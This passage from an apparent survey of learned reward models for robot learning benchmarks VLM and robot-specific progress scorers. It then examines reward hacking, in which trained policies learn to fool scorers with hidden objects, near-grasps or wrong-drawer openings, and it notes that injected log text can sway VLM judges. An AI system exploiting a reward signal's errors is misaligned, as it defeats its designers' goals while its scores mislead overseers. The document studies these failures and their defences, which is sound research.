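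| Visibility | The camera misses the decisive moment | A wrist camera facing the front of a drawer while the robot puts something inside |

The first three are rare in ordinary recordings, so Liang and colleagues chose attempts that contain them. The error rates therefore don't estimate how often a scorer would be wrong during normal practice.

They tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen are versions of 14 methods built for robots, including several described earlier that were trained on time labels or synthetic failures. Seven are general-purpose VLMs, and the last is Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

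### Detecting lost progress

The main test follows RoboPulse++, a benchmark that accompanies *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), and checks only whether a scorer's output moves in the same direction as the reference score. At one frame per second, the reference changed between neighboring frames 17,381 times, and 1,702 of those changes (9.8%) were decreases. If a scorer's output stayed the same when the reference changed, that counted as a mistake. The test skips seconds in which the reference stays level, so it doesn't check whether a scorer rewards waiting.

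Answering "rising" every time would be right 90% of the time, which makes accuracy a poor measure. Liang and colleagues instead report precision, the share of reported falls that are real, and recall, the share of real falls that the evaluator reports. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The best F1 for falls from a single camera was 0.366, which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol achieved when it received the whole video in order. Its precision was 0.736 and its recall 0.244, so about three-quarters of the falls it reported were real, but it missed about three-quarters of the real ones. Answering "falling" every time would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.098 and an F1 of 0.178.

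| Evaluator, one camera | VOC | Final ranking (Kendall's τ) | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | F1 on falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
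| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.271 | 0.167 | 0.422 | 0.240 |
| Robometer 4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.503 | 0.182 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |

RoboReward is the clearest example of how little VOC measures. Its VOC of 0.807 is among the highest of the robot-specific models, but it detected only 4% of falls, partly because it has five grades and was trained to judge complete videos. In this test, it graded 16 progressively longer parts of each video, and its grade didn't change in 73% of the comparisons.

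Most other robot-specific models instead report too many falls. For 17 of the 18 that could score a single camera view, at least 79% of reported falls were false. The median model reported a fall in a quarter of the seconds in which the task was advancing, and TOPReward did so in 44% of them. A reward equal to the change in score would penalize the robot in all those seconds. The general-purpose VLMs gave far fewer false alarms when they received the whole video, but they missed 76% to 93% of the real falls.

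Liang and colleagues also looked at 131 attempts in which progress didn't rise steadily to completion. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the reference on most of these attempts. This was true of Robometer's scores on 75% of the attempts and of GPT-6.1 Sol's on 39%. The median difference between the two correlations was small for every evaluator, so the scores tended to follow elapsed time but didn't depend on it completely.

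The low F1 scores are partly due to how the reference software assigns credit. It gives temporary credit while the robot attempts part of the task and withdraws it if the attempt fails, which accounts for about half the falls (863). A scorer that never gave credit for a bad grasp would have none to withdraw, but the test would still count its unchanged score as a missed fall. RRM-Bench-1K also includes changes near the boundaries between events, which RoboPulse++ leaves out because their timing is uncertain. Neither choice explains why so many models report falls while the robot is making progress.

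### Which losses scorers miss

The other falls have clearer physical causes, and how well a model detects them depends on what they look like. A model that reports many falls will match some real ones by chance, so Liang and colleagues compared its recall for each cause with how often it reported a fall anywhere.

Drops and failed releases caused 704 falls. After these errors, every general-purpose VLM reported a fall at a rate 10 to 36 percentage points above its overall rate. The increase was at most 4 points after the robot put something in the wrong place, which caused 54 falls. When given whole videos, the VLMs detected at most 6% of these wrong placements. Robometer reported a fall after wrong placements at a rate 19 points above its overall rate, but no robot-specific model detected more than half of them.

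A dropped object looks like a setback in any task, but a scorer has to check the instruction to tell a wrong placement from a correct one. In the basket example, the score from Claude Opus 5.5 rose to full progress as the robot released the product into the wrong basket. Liang and colleagues plot scores from nine evaluators for that attempt, and only VLAC-Cut's ended near zero.

Another test checked whether the models use the instruction by giving them a narrower one for the same video. When the robot had finished the narrower task but not the full one, the video should score higher under the narrower instruction. General-purpose VLMs scored it higher in 68–90% of these comparisons, but VLAC-Cut did so in only 39% and the Robo-Dopamine models in 29–38%. This suggests that VLAC-Cut and the Robo-Dopamine models often don't use the instruction to decide when a task is complete.

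Only 66 drops in the correct score came from undoing a finished result, all in seven attempts, so the results for individual models are uncertain. Robometer detected 55% of these drops and a newer 8B version of Robo-Dopamine detected 68%, while VLAC-Cut detected 15% and RoboReward none. When the robot knocked over the shelf of books, the correct score dropped to zero. Scores from five of the nine evaluators fell to 0.05 or below, but those from VLAC-Cut and another model, PRIMO-R1, ended higher than before the shelf fell.

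Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues give examples in which Robometer's score drops sharply after the robot drops or spills something. Those examples are consistent with Robometer's results on undone work, but it detected only 26% of falls across all causes.

*RoboValue* found similar weaknesses on 35 other tasks, 15 simulated and 20 real. The robots' human operators recorded three responses to the same kind of error: ignoring it, correcting it, and trying but failing to correct it. Even models that estimated progress well had trouble recognizing a successful correction. In one example, the score rebounded after a failed correction, so a policy trained on that score could earn reward for making corrective motions whether or not they worked. In another, the score rose while the video played backward.

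### Choosing between finished attempts

Judging a whole attempt is easier, and the results are much better. RRM-Bench-1K has 28 tasks in which some attempts got further than others. For each of these tasks, Liang and colleagues checked whether the attempt with the highest final score was also the most complete. It was 85% of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol, and 75% of the time with Jev 1.14 and Flora-Rewarder. A random choice would be right 44% of the time, and TOPReward did worse, at 38%.

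Final scores can also filter a collection of recordings. Among randomly chosen attempts, 47% were complete successes. After keeping only the tenth with the highest scores, the share of complete successes was:

- 100% with Robometer
- 93% with RoboReward
- 90% with Flora-Rewarder
- 87% with GPT-6.1 Sol
- 45% with ProcVLM
- 40% with VLAC-8B, an earlier relative of VLAC-Cut

RoboReward was the worst model at detecting falls but one of the best filters, because mistakes in the middle of a video don't matter for filtering if the model scores the ending correctly. Keeping one recording in ten is also an easy test, because the model can reject every doubtful case. A team that needed half of its recordings would have to rely on the model's less certain judgments.

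The more difficult errors are failures that score like successes. Liang and colleagues took 34 failed attempts from the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites and checked whether each one's final score reached the median for completed attempts at the same task. This happened for 3% of the failures (one attempt) with Flora-Rewarder, 6% with GPT-6.1 Sol, 9% with Robometer, 50% with VLAC-Cut and 72% with VLAC-8B. So although VLAC-Cut had the highest F1 on falls among single-camera robot-specific models, it would be a poor choice for judging success.

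### When the camera doesn't show the result

Annotators labeled 715 of the videos as showing enough to judge the task, 374 as showing part of what was needed, and 28 as showing too little. For 347 of the limited views, another camera had a sufficient view of the same attempt, so Liang and colleagues could compare scores for identical events. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls, was lower with the limited view for 24 of 26 evaluators, by up to 0.129.

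None of the evaluators could mark the view as insufficient. In 22 videos, the task wasn't visible. When six of the seven VLMs compared pairs of neighboring frames from those videos, they rated progress as rising in 55–99% of cases. But the prompt required them to answer "rising" or "falling" even when the images were ambiguous, so this doesn't show that they would have answered "rising" if they could have abstained. When the VLMs scored the whole video, their scores stayed almost constant. This was reasonable because the view gave no evidence of progress, but the test counted it as an error because the task was advancing out of sight.

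A constant or low score can still mean either that the robot made no progress or that the camera couldn't show it. In one successful attempt, the robot put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which couldn't show the opener going in. Used as a reward, the second score would penalize the robot for a success. If the model could answer "cannot tell", software could check another camera or leave that moment out of training. According to Liang and colleagues, the closest existing output is ProgressLM's "unanswerable" response, but it flags a mismatch with a reference demonstration rather than a missing view.

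Extra cameras can supply the missing evidence. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of frames from 205 clips with three synchronized views, its F1 on falls rose from 0.348 with the main camera to 0.514 with all three. Its Macro-F1 with all three was also higher than that of a majority vote among its single-camera answers, so seeing the views together helped. When the VLMs scored whole videos, however, a vote did better than putting all the views in one request.

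The Robo-Dopamine models have separate inputs for several cameras, and their Macro-F1 rose by 0.07 to 0.10 on three-camera videos. A limited main view plus two others worked better than a sufficient view alone. Some of this gain may come from using the models as intended, since the single-camera test put the same image in all three inputs. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views as tiles in one image, didn't improve. Changing which camera filled the main input also changed many answers, so the order of the cameras still matters. The evaluators received only images and instructions, so the test can't show whether gripper readings would also help when a view is blocked.

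### Query style and model size

The same VLM can give quite different rewards depending on the question. Liang and colleagues asked each of the seven VLMs to compare pairs of neighboring frames, and separately to give a percentage for every frame of a whole video.

| GPT-6.1 Sol, one camera | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | F1 on falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of frames | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 |
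| Whole video | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |

All seven VLMs caught more real falls but raised more false alarms when scoring pairs than when scoring a whole video. One likely explanation is that a pair exposes every small change, while scoring a whole video smooths changes out. Neither method was always better overall. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Macro-F1 of 0.621 with pairs, 0.564 with the whole video in order and 0.528 with GVL's shuffled frames. Always answering "rising" gives 0.474, higher than half of the single-camera robot-specific models.

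Text in the prompt can also affect the scores. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) describes a test on 240 short intervals from RoboPulse++ in which adding one sentence from a supposed robot log, with the images unchanged, could switch a VLM's answer from falling progress to rising progress. In systems that put telemetry in the prompt, a log entry that wrongly reports a successful grasp could therefore outweigh a clear picture of an empty gripper.

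Making a robot-specific model larger had little effect on how well it detected changes. Liang and colleagues compared two sizes in each of four series, with 2 to 4 billion parameters in the smaller model and 8 billion in the larger. The larger model's Macro-F1 differed from the smaller's by −0.007 to +0.027. In ranking finished attempts, the larger version of the original Robo-Dopamine did better than the smaller (Kendall's τ of 0.263 against 0.113), but the larger RynnValue did slightly worse (0.390 against 0.419). Lee and colleagues had found that the 8B version of RoboReward graded attempts more accurately than the 4B version, so a larger model may grade finished attempts better without scoring each moment much better. These comparisons don't cover models far above 8 billion parameters.

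### Agreement with people on harder tasks

RRM-Bench-1K measures whether the robot met the stated requirements, but people also care about how it did so. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared scores from ReWiND, GVL using GPT-5, and the 8B version of Robo-Dopamine with human judgments from RoboArena. They used 723 tasks with two to six attempts each and measured how often each scorer put two attempts in the same order as the human scores did. Random guessing would match the human order half the time.

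| Type of task | Number of tasks | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking and placing | 427 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Reorienting objects | 68 | Low to mid 0.6s |
| Pouring | 30 | Low to mid 0.6s |
| Using a tool | 47 | 0.52–0.62 |

Robo-Dopamine's goal picture came from a successful attempt that the researchers left out of the test.

The scorers missed mistakes in two examples. In one, the instruction was to lift a lid off a bowl and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. The robot hit the bowl with the lid, but all three scorers gave the attempt high rewards. In the other, the robot spilled nuts outside the plate while pouring, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. Both robots completed most of the visible motion, and the mistakes took up a small part of the image.

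Tian and colleagues conclude that current scorers systematically over-reward unsafe or careless behavior. The rankings are weaker evidence for this than the examples. A scorer can put two attempts in the wrong order by overrating the worse one or underrating the better one, and agreement with human rankings doesn't distinguish these errors. Tian and colleagues may also have added errors by summing the reward over all the steps of an attempt, which favors slow attempts if the reward is a progress level. Sampling the same number of frames from every attempt would avoid this.

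### Adding examples of failure

Tian and colleagues argue that scorers need more recordings of bad behavior. To support this, they added examples of failure to GVL's prompt in three stages, without retraining any model.

1. A language model summarized the RoboArena evaluators' comments on each task into a short list of typical failures. This text alone made little difference.
2. They added images from real failed attempts to the text. Agreement with people improved by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking, placing and pushing, where failures are often easy to see.
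3. They also added a score for each moment of a failed attempt. Agreement improved by about 10% even on tool use and pouring, the hardest tasks.

RoboArena has no moment-by-moment scores, so the third stage used GVL to create them. GVL scored a pair of attempts ten times, with some randomness in its answers. The researchers kept a set of scores whose totals ranked the pair the same way a person had, and used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. Human preferences determined which scores to keep and the text came from human comments, so none of the three versions worked without human labels.

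The experiment shows that feedback about a task can help a VLM judge that task. It is much weaker evidence that a large collection of failures would help on new tasks, because the examples came from the same tasks as the test. The experiment also didn't test adding successful examples to the prompt instead. Ma and colleagues had already found that one successful demonstration could greatly improve GVL's VOC, so some of the gain may come from having any example of the task.

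Adding failed recordings to Robometer's training data improved its ranking of attempts, which is more direct evidence for including failure data. VLAC-Cut was trained on recordings that included failures, setbacks and recoveries, but it still scored half of the difficult failures as highly as a success. Adding more failures may not be enough if their labels don't identify what went wrong, because a dropped object and a misplaced one require different checks.

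Tian and colleagues argue that missing sensor data, such as force and touch, can't explain all of the errors, because people noticed these failures without such data. They also object to having scorers estimate their own uncertainty instead of collecting more failures, because successful recordings alone give little basis for estimating how often a scorer will mistake a failure for a success.

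## How policies exploit errors in a generated reward

A scorer that labels one failure in a thousand as a success would look nearly perfect on a fixed set of recordings. But a policy trained on its scores may learn to produce that kind of failure every time.

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the behavior a reward function scores highly and the behavior the designer wants. Reward hacking occurs when a policy gets more reward by exploiting that mismatch. It doesn't require intent to cheat, because the learning algorithm reinforces actions that preceded a high score, whether or not the score was correct.

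The instruction may leave something out. "Put the red cube in the bowl" doesn't mention the glass beside the bowl, so a robot that knocks over the glass can still get full reward from a model that follows the instruction exactly. The reward model can also misperceive the scene, as when a cube behind the bowl looks as if it were inside. Finally, the policy can reach situations missing from the reward model's training data. Demonstrations probably don't include a robot turning the bowl upside down over the cube, so a model trained on them has little basis for choosing between a score of 0.1 and 0.9.

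Better wording protects the glass, and a second camera may show the cube behind the bowl, but the model probably needs examples of overturned bowls to score them reliably. The categories overlap, since a model may misperceive a scene because its training data contained nothing similar. Even perfect scores can train the wrong behavior if the rule that converts them into rewards favors waiting.

### Why training finds errors that tests miss

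Suppose one attempt in a thousand leaves the cube behind the bowl, where the scorer mistakes it for a success. A test set of 500 recordings has a 61% chance of containing no such attempt. A policy that practices 5,000 times will produce about five, even if its behavior never changes. Each one earns a high reward, so later practice contains more of them. If the scorer instead underrates a good way of grasping, the policy tends to use it less often, so later recordings contain less evidence of the error.

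Many training methods limit how far the policy can move from its starting behavior. A common measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two policies behave identically. Training maximizes the average score minus β times this divergence, so a smaller β allows a larger change. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, use the known solution to this problem:

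$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the starting policy's probability of producing trajectory τ, and r(τ) is the trajectory's score. Suppose ordinary failures score 0.3, real successes score 0.9, and attempts that leave the cube behind the bowl score 1.0.

| β | Ordinary failures | Successes | Cube behind bowl | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
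| Before training | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 96.4% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 66% | 18% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | Under 0.1% | 57% | 42% | 0.94 |
| 0.02 | Under 0.1% | 6% | 94% | 0.99 |

The success rate rises to 66% and then falls sharply, but the average score rises in every row. A team that chose a policy by score alone would pick one that succeeds less often than every other trained policy except the one that barely changed.

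### When a proxy can be hacked

In the theory of reward hacking, the reward used for training is a proxy for the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. If all stochastic policies are allowed, no proxy meets this condition unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return or both rank all policies the same way.

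A policy can earn a higher proxy return while succeeding less often, even if the scorer rates success far above every failure. If the scorer in the cube example gave 0.9 for a success, 0.3 for an ordinary failure, and 0.4 instead of 1.0 for leaving the cube behind the bowl, a policy that succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise fails in the ordinary way would average 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. A policy that succeeds 49% of the time and otherwise leaves the cube behind the bowl would average 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.645.

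However, the best policy under this proxy still succeeds every time. A proxy is hackable if some increase in its return would lower the true return, whether or not training ends there. Skalse and colleagues also show that useful unhackable proxies always exist when policies are restricted to deterministic ones or to a finite set.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition of reward hacking, in which the optimized policy must have a lower true reward than a chosen base policy. A robot that learns to exploit a scoring error but still succeeds more often than it did under the base policy wouldn't count as reward hacking.

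Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true reward changes during training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They worked with language models and used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They optimized against proxy models trained on its labels and tracked the gold score. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed this curve, as written out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024):

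$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the size of the reward model and its training set. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. It returns to 0, with the whole gain lost, at *e* times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Over-optimization is the part after the peak, where *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the proxy reward as still rising while the true reward falls. The fitted constants come from text generation, so they can't be used to set a safe limit for a robot.

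This decline can happen even when the learned reward's average error is low. Luo and colleagues cite a result by Fluri and colleagues (2025) that a learned reward with low training error can still produce a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy's true return is far below the best possible. Suppose a scorer is correct on all but one of 10,000 attempts, and gives that one failed attempt a 1 instead of a 0. Its average error is 0.0001, but a policy that always repeats that attempt gets a perfect score without completing the task.

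### Exploits of general-purpose VLMs

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested generated rewards under conditions that gave policies ample opportunity to find errors. Each policy began with random actions and learned only from a model's progress scores, with no demonstrations, success signals or true rewards. The 40 tasks, drawn from four simulators and a real robot arm, included lifting a can, opening a drawer and sliding a puck into a net.

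Policies reached a success rate of at least 50% on seven tasks when GPT-5 supplied the scores and on five when Gemini did. Most models trained specifically to score robots produced worse policies, with success rates near zero outside Meta-World.

To learn why policies failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared the highest progress the scorer reported with the true result. A high score with low true success indicated reward hacking. If both were low, the reward had been too weak or noisy to learn from. When GPT-5 or a Gemini model was the scorer, policies failed mostly through reward hacking. These models sometimes scored a hidden object as lifted, or a gripper near an object as holding it, and the policies learned to create views that produced these mistakes.

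The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause:

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model saw a success that hadn't happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Model relied on a scene that merely resembled the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Model missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
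| Object's state was unclear from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

These are shares of each model's failures, so they don't show how often a policy fooled it.

The prompts may explain part of GPT-5's result. GPT-5 received two frames and its own previous score, with no warning that the score might be wrong or that progress could fall. An early false rise in the score could therefore carry over into later scores. Gemini's prompt included both warnings and an instruction to estimate conservatively, yet reward hacking was still Gemini's main problem.

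### How SOLE-R1 scores a video

Schroeder and colleagues built SOLE-R1 from Qwen3-VL-8B to resist these exploits. At each moment, the model takes the instruction, the first frame, several recent frames and its previous score. It writes what has changed, whether the change helped and what the robot should do next, then gives a progress score between −100 and 100. The reward is this score, limited to a fixed range and rescaled.

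This reward depends on the level of progress, but no success signal ended the attempts, so the robot could not collect more reward by hovering short of the goal than by reaching it.

The training data includes failures made in a simulator. Software inserts random actions into a demonstration, then either stops the attempt or guides the robot back toward a later point in the demonstration. For pick-and-place tasks, the failures are spread evenly over seven levels, from never approaching the object to failing to put it down. The progress label comes from two distances:

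$$y_t = (1-w)\,d_t^{\text{gripper–object}} + w\,d_t^{\text{object–goal}}, \qquad v_t = \frac{y_{\max}-y_t}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}$$

People tune the weight *w* for each task. The software presumably takes the maximum and minimum from the full demonstration, because taking them from a failed attempt alone would give that attempt's best moment a label of 1. The simulator's distances also determine the written reasoning, such as a statement that the gripper has moved closer, and a VLM then varies the wording.

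For real recordings, the software can only reverse parts of successful videos and use elapsed time as the label. A VLM receives the correct progress value and then writes the reasoning. The simulated and real videos, about 41,000 in total, supply 1.2 million passages of reasoning. Another 2.8 million come from other collections, many of them about spatial relations or changes between images.

In the first training phase, SOLE-R1 learns to reproduce the reasoning and scores. Because the score is a tiny part of each answer, a second phase uses reinforcement learning to reward accuracy directly, with up to 1.5 points for a score close to the label and 0.5 for the correct format. Adding this phase improved policy learning in all the test environments.

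For a new task, people only have to write a one-sentence description and, on the real robot, reset the scene. The training data depends on much more human work, including the original demonstrations and the weights for the simulated tasks.

### What SOLE-R1 achieved, and what still fooled it

Policies trained with SOLE-R1 reached 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks. The test was lenient because an attempt counted as successful if the robot met the goal at any moment, even if it lifted a can and then dropped it. The real-robot results come from only one training run per task.

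SOLE-R1 failed mostly by scoring progress too low rather than by reporting false successes. It missed brief events such as a button click or a latch opening, so the robot received no reward for real progress and might keep tapping a handle or hovering near an object. Policies could still exploit some other errors. SOLE-R1 gave partial credit when a gripper was near a handle it hadn't pulled, and it occasionally reported a success that hadn't happened.

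When Schroeder and colleagues removed the simulated failures from the training data, reward hacking increased substantially, even though the data still contained reversed videos. The policies found states that looked close to success, such as a hand aligned with an object it had never grasped. Removing the general data on space and time also increased reward hacking. Removing the written reasoning instead made the scores flatter and noisier, and more policies failed for lack of a useful reward.

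SOLE-R1 could also steer a pretrained policy toward one of several possible goals in a cluttered simulated scene. Success rose from 2% to a median of 12%, while training with a sparse reward failed completely.

### When the scorer also ends the attempt

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compared Robometer and RoboReward on a real robot. Each model supplied the reward and decided when the task was finished, and people only reset the scene. The starting policy was π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model that turns random noise into actions. The training method, DSRL, keeps π0 fixed and learns which noise to feed into it.

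| Task | Starting policy | After training with RoboReward | After training with Robometer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One stage | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Two stages | 20% | 20% | 70% |

RoboReward gave top grades for picking up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the wrong choice. On the two-stage task, a false success could also move the robot to the second stage too early.

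Each success rate comes from 20 trials. RoboReward's coarse grades may also explain part of the gap. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, RoboReward's one-stage result isn't reward hacking, because the policy still improved on its starting point. Robometer has the same weakness in other settings. Luo and colleagues found that training on its scores can increase wrong-object failures even as the success rate rises.

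### Withholding reward when a match is poor

A robot can get a reward for a failed grasp because the scene looks roughly like a successful one. *RARM* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) addresses this by giving no reward unless the scene closely matches a demonstration.

RARM's reward model compares pairs of five-frame clips. It learned from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles to give high scores to clips from the same part of a video and low scores to clips from elsewhere or clips played backward. For a new task, the software cuts one successful recording into overlapping clips and assigns each a progress value from its position in time. During practice, it compares the robot's latest clip $c_t$ with every reference clip and finds the best match, $r_j$, whose progress value is $q_j$. Progress is then

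$$p_t = \begin{cases} q_j & \text{if } g(c_t,r_j)\ge\delta_j \text{ and } q_j>p_{t-1}\\ p_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *g* is the comparison score. The reward is 1 when progress rises and 0 otherwise.

The threshold $\delta_j$ is 0.5 below the highest score that reference clip *j* gets when compared with the demonstration's own clips. Suppose the highest score for the clip of the gripper closing on the cube is 2.0, so its threshold is 1.5. If an empty grasp matches this clip better than any other reference clip but scores only 1.2, the robot gets no reward. A threshold that is too strict rejects nearly every clip and makes the reward almost sparse.

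Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding a shirt, counting a point each time a model's progress estimate passed its previous best. The failure earned half as many points as the success with RARM, 88% as many with Robometer, and 97% as many with GVL. Without the threshold, RARM gave the failure about 1.89 times as many points as the success. The threshold mattered in this example, partly because the comparison scores were so unreliable without it.

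They also trained π0 with DSRL on a real two-armed robot. The table shows successes in 30 trials after 90 practice attempts.

| Task | Starting policy | Sparse reward | Robometer | RARM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass a container between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the container task, Robometer's dense reward did much worse than a simple success signal. The real-robot results don't isolate the effect of RARM's threshold, but removing the threshold lowered performance on two simulated tasks. RARM still needed one successful recording per task, and an operator marked every practice attempt as a success or failure.

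Close matching to a demonstration may not prevent failures in which the robot handles the wrong object. On a simulated pulling task, RARM worked about as well when the demonstration showed an object with a different color, shape and texture. This makes demonstrations easier to reuse, but it suggests that RARM might also reward handling a blue cube when the task calls for a red one. Tasks that repeat a motion are also difficult, because one clip can match several moments.

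### Several scorers and several cameras

An ensemble scores each attempt with several reward models. If three models give 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 to an attempt that overturns the bowl, using the lowest score keeps the policy from exploiting the first model's mistake. Ensembles help with errors in unfamiliar situations, where separately trained models are likely to disagree. They don't help if all three models make the same mistake, such as overrating an attempt that leaves the cube behind the bowl.

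Luo and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2024), who used ensembles to make optimization more conservative, but they worked with language models. Robo-Dopamine's optional check for disagreement between its estimates works on a similar principle.

Extra cameras address exploits that depend on hiding the result. In RRM-Bench-1K, GPT-6.1 Sol detected lost progress better from three views than from one. But when GPT-5 and Gemini supplied rewards for ten simple Meta-World tasks, Schroeder and colleagues found that policies did better if the models received only the outside view than if they also received images from the wrist camera. On the real robot, the models sometimes mistook the combined images for pictures of several robots. SOLE-R1, which had learned from combined views, used both cameras. A second camera therefore helps only if the scorer can relate the two images, so its benefit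 should be tested before training begins.

### Limiting how far the policy can move

A KL penalty makes a rare exploit less likely to become the policy's usual behavior during training. In the cube example, false successes made up 18% of attempts at β = 0.1 and 94% at β = 0.02. But the penalty also limits useful learning, and at β = 0.5 the policy succeeded only 3.2% of the time.

The penalty also can't remove an exploit that the starting policy already produces. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures increased with KL distance at every checkpoint of Robometer training, so gentler optimization only slowed the increase. DSRL instead limits the robot by keeping π0 fixed and changing only its noise. RoboReward could still reinforce picking up the wrong object, because π0 sometimes did that before training.

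### Retraining on the policy's failures

The policy's own attempts can supply the failures missing from a reward model's training data. In a test on two simulated tasks, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues found that policies learned faster from a version of Robometer trained with failed attempts than from versions trained without them. The failed attempts had been collected earlier, so the test doesn't show whether updating the model during practice would stop a new exploit.

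Yang and colleagues' method, PROGRESSOR, updates its reward model during practice, using new attempts to reduce overconfident progress estimates. REDS and SARM2 also learn from the policy's own attempts, which an automatic rule labels in REDS and people label in SARM2.

The source of the new labels matters because the existing model can't reliably identify its own false successes. If it gives the maximum score to an attempt that leaves the cube behind the bowl, and the software adds that attempt to the training data as a success, retraining reinforces the error. A person could instead check a sample of the highest-scoring attempts, where exploits are most likely to appear. This takes far less work than labeling every attempt, but the method would then use some human labels.

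## When task success and wrong-object failures rise together

Luo and colleagues studied wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction didn't name. This exploit became more common while the success rate rose, which makes it harder to notice than one that keeps the success rate near zero. In their CriticHack experiments, a policy trains on the scores of a fixed reward model, while a simulator separately records which objects the robot moved.

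### The drawer experiment

The main task uses a simulated cabinet with three drawers and the instruction "open the middle drawer". An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. The upper drawer starts partly open, and an attempt is a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls it more than 20 mm further without completing the task. In most of the remaining failures, the robot makes little progress on any drawer.

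The policy is a diffusion policy, which refines random noise in several steps into a short sequence of arm movements. It had learned only by imitation, partly from 167 demonstrations of the task, so no reward model had influenced it. Luo and colleagues then trained it with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, or 5,040 attempts per training run.

Robometer received eight frames from each attempt, and the reward was the probability of success it gave for the last frame. The policy got this reward once, at the end of the attempt, and Robometer's progress scores were not used. The control runs differed only in the reward, which was the distance the middle drawer had opened, as measured by the simulator, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1.

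Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the average percentage-point changes after training.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer opening, from the simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's online training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

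With Robometer, success rose to about 27% and wrong-object failures to 25%. Each of the five Robometer runs increased wrong-object failures by at least 9.2 points, while none of the control runs increased them by more than 4.1. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results. The runs differed only in the reward, so the reward must have caused the difference.

The success figures also include some wrong-object failures, because an attempt counts as a success even if the robot opens both drawers. Across all eight Robometer runs, the success rate rose by 10.0 points, but the share of attempts that opened the middle drawer without pulling the upper one past the 20 mm limit rose by only 4.8 points. That share rose by 10.8 points in the control runs.

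RoboReward-8B, from Lee and colleagues, had the same effect. The reward here was the average of the model's five possible grades, weighted by the probability it gave each one. So two reward models with different training data and output formats encouraged the same mistake.

The last row of the table shows results for the method that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used to train policies with Robometer. It subtracts 1 point per step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the attempt when the success probability exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues checked this rule on 4,464 stored drawer attempts. It would have reported success in 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the real successes. It would also have stopped the wrong-object failures earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for the successes. Stopping early avoids further deductions, so opening the wrong drawer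 usually gave a higher total reward than opening the right one. In the training runs, the policy received this total as one reward at the end, and every attempt ran for its full length.

### The same policies on a real robot

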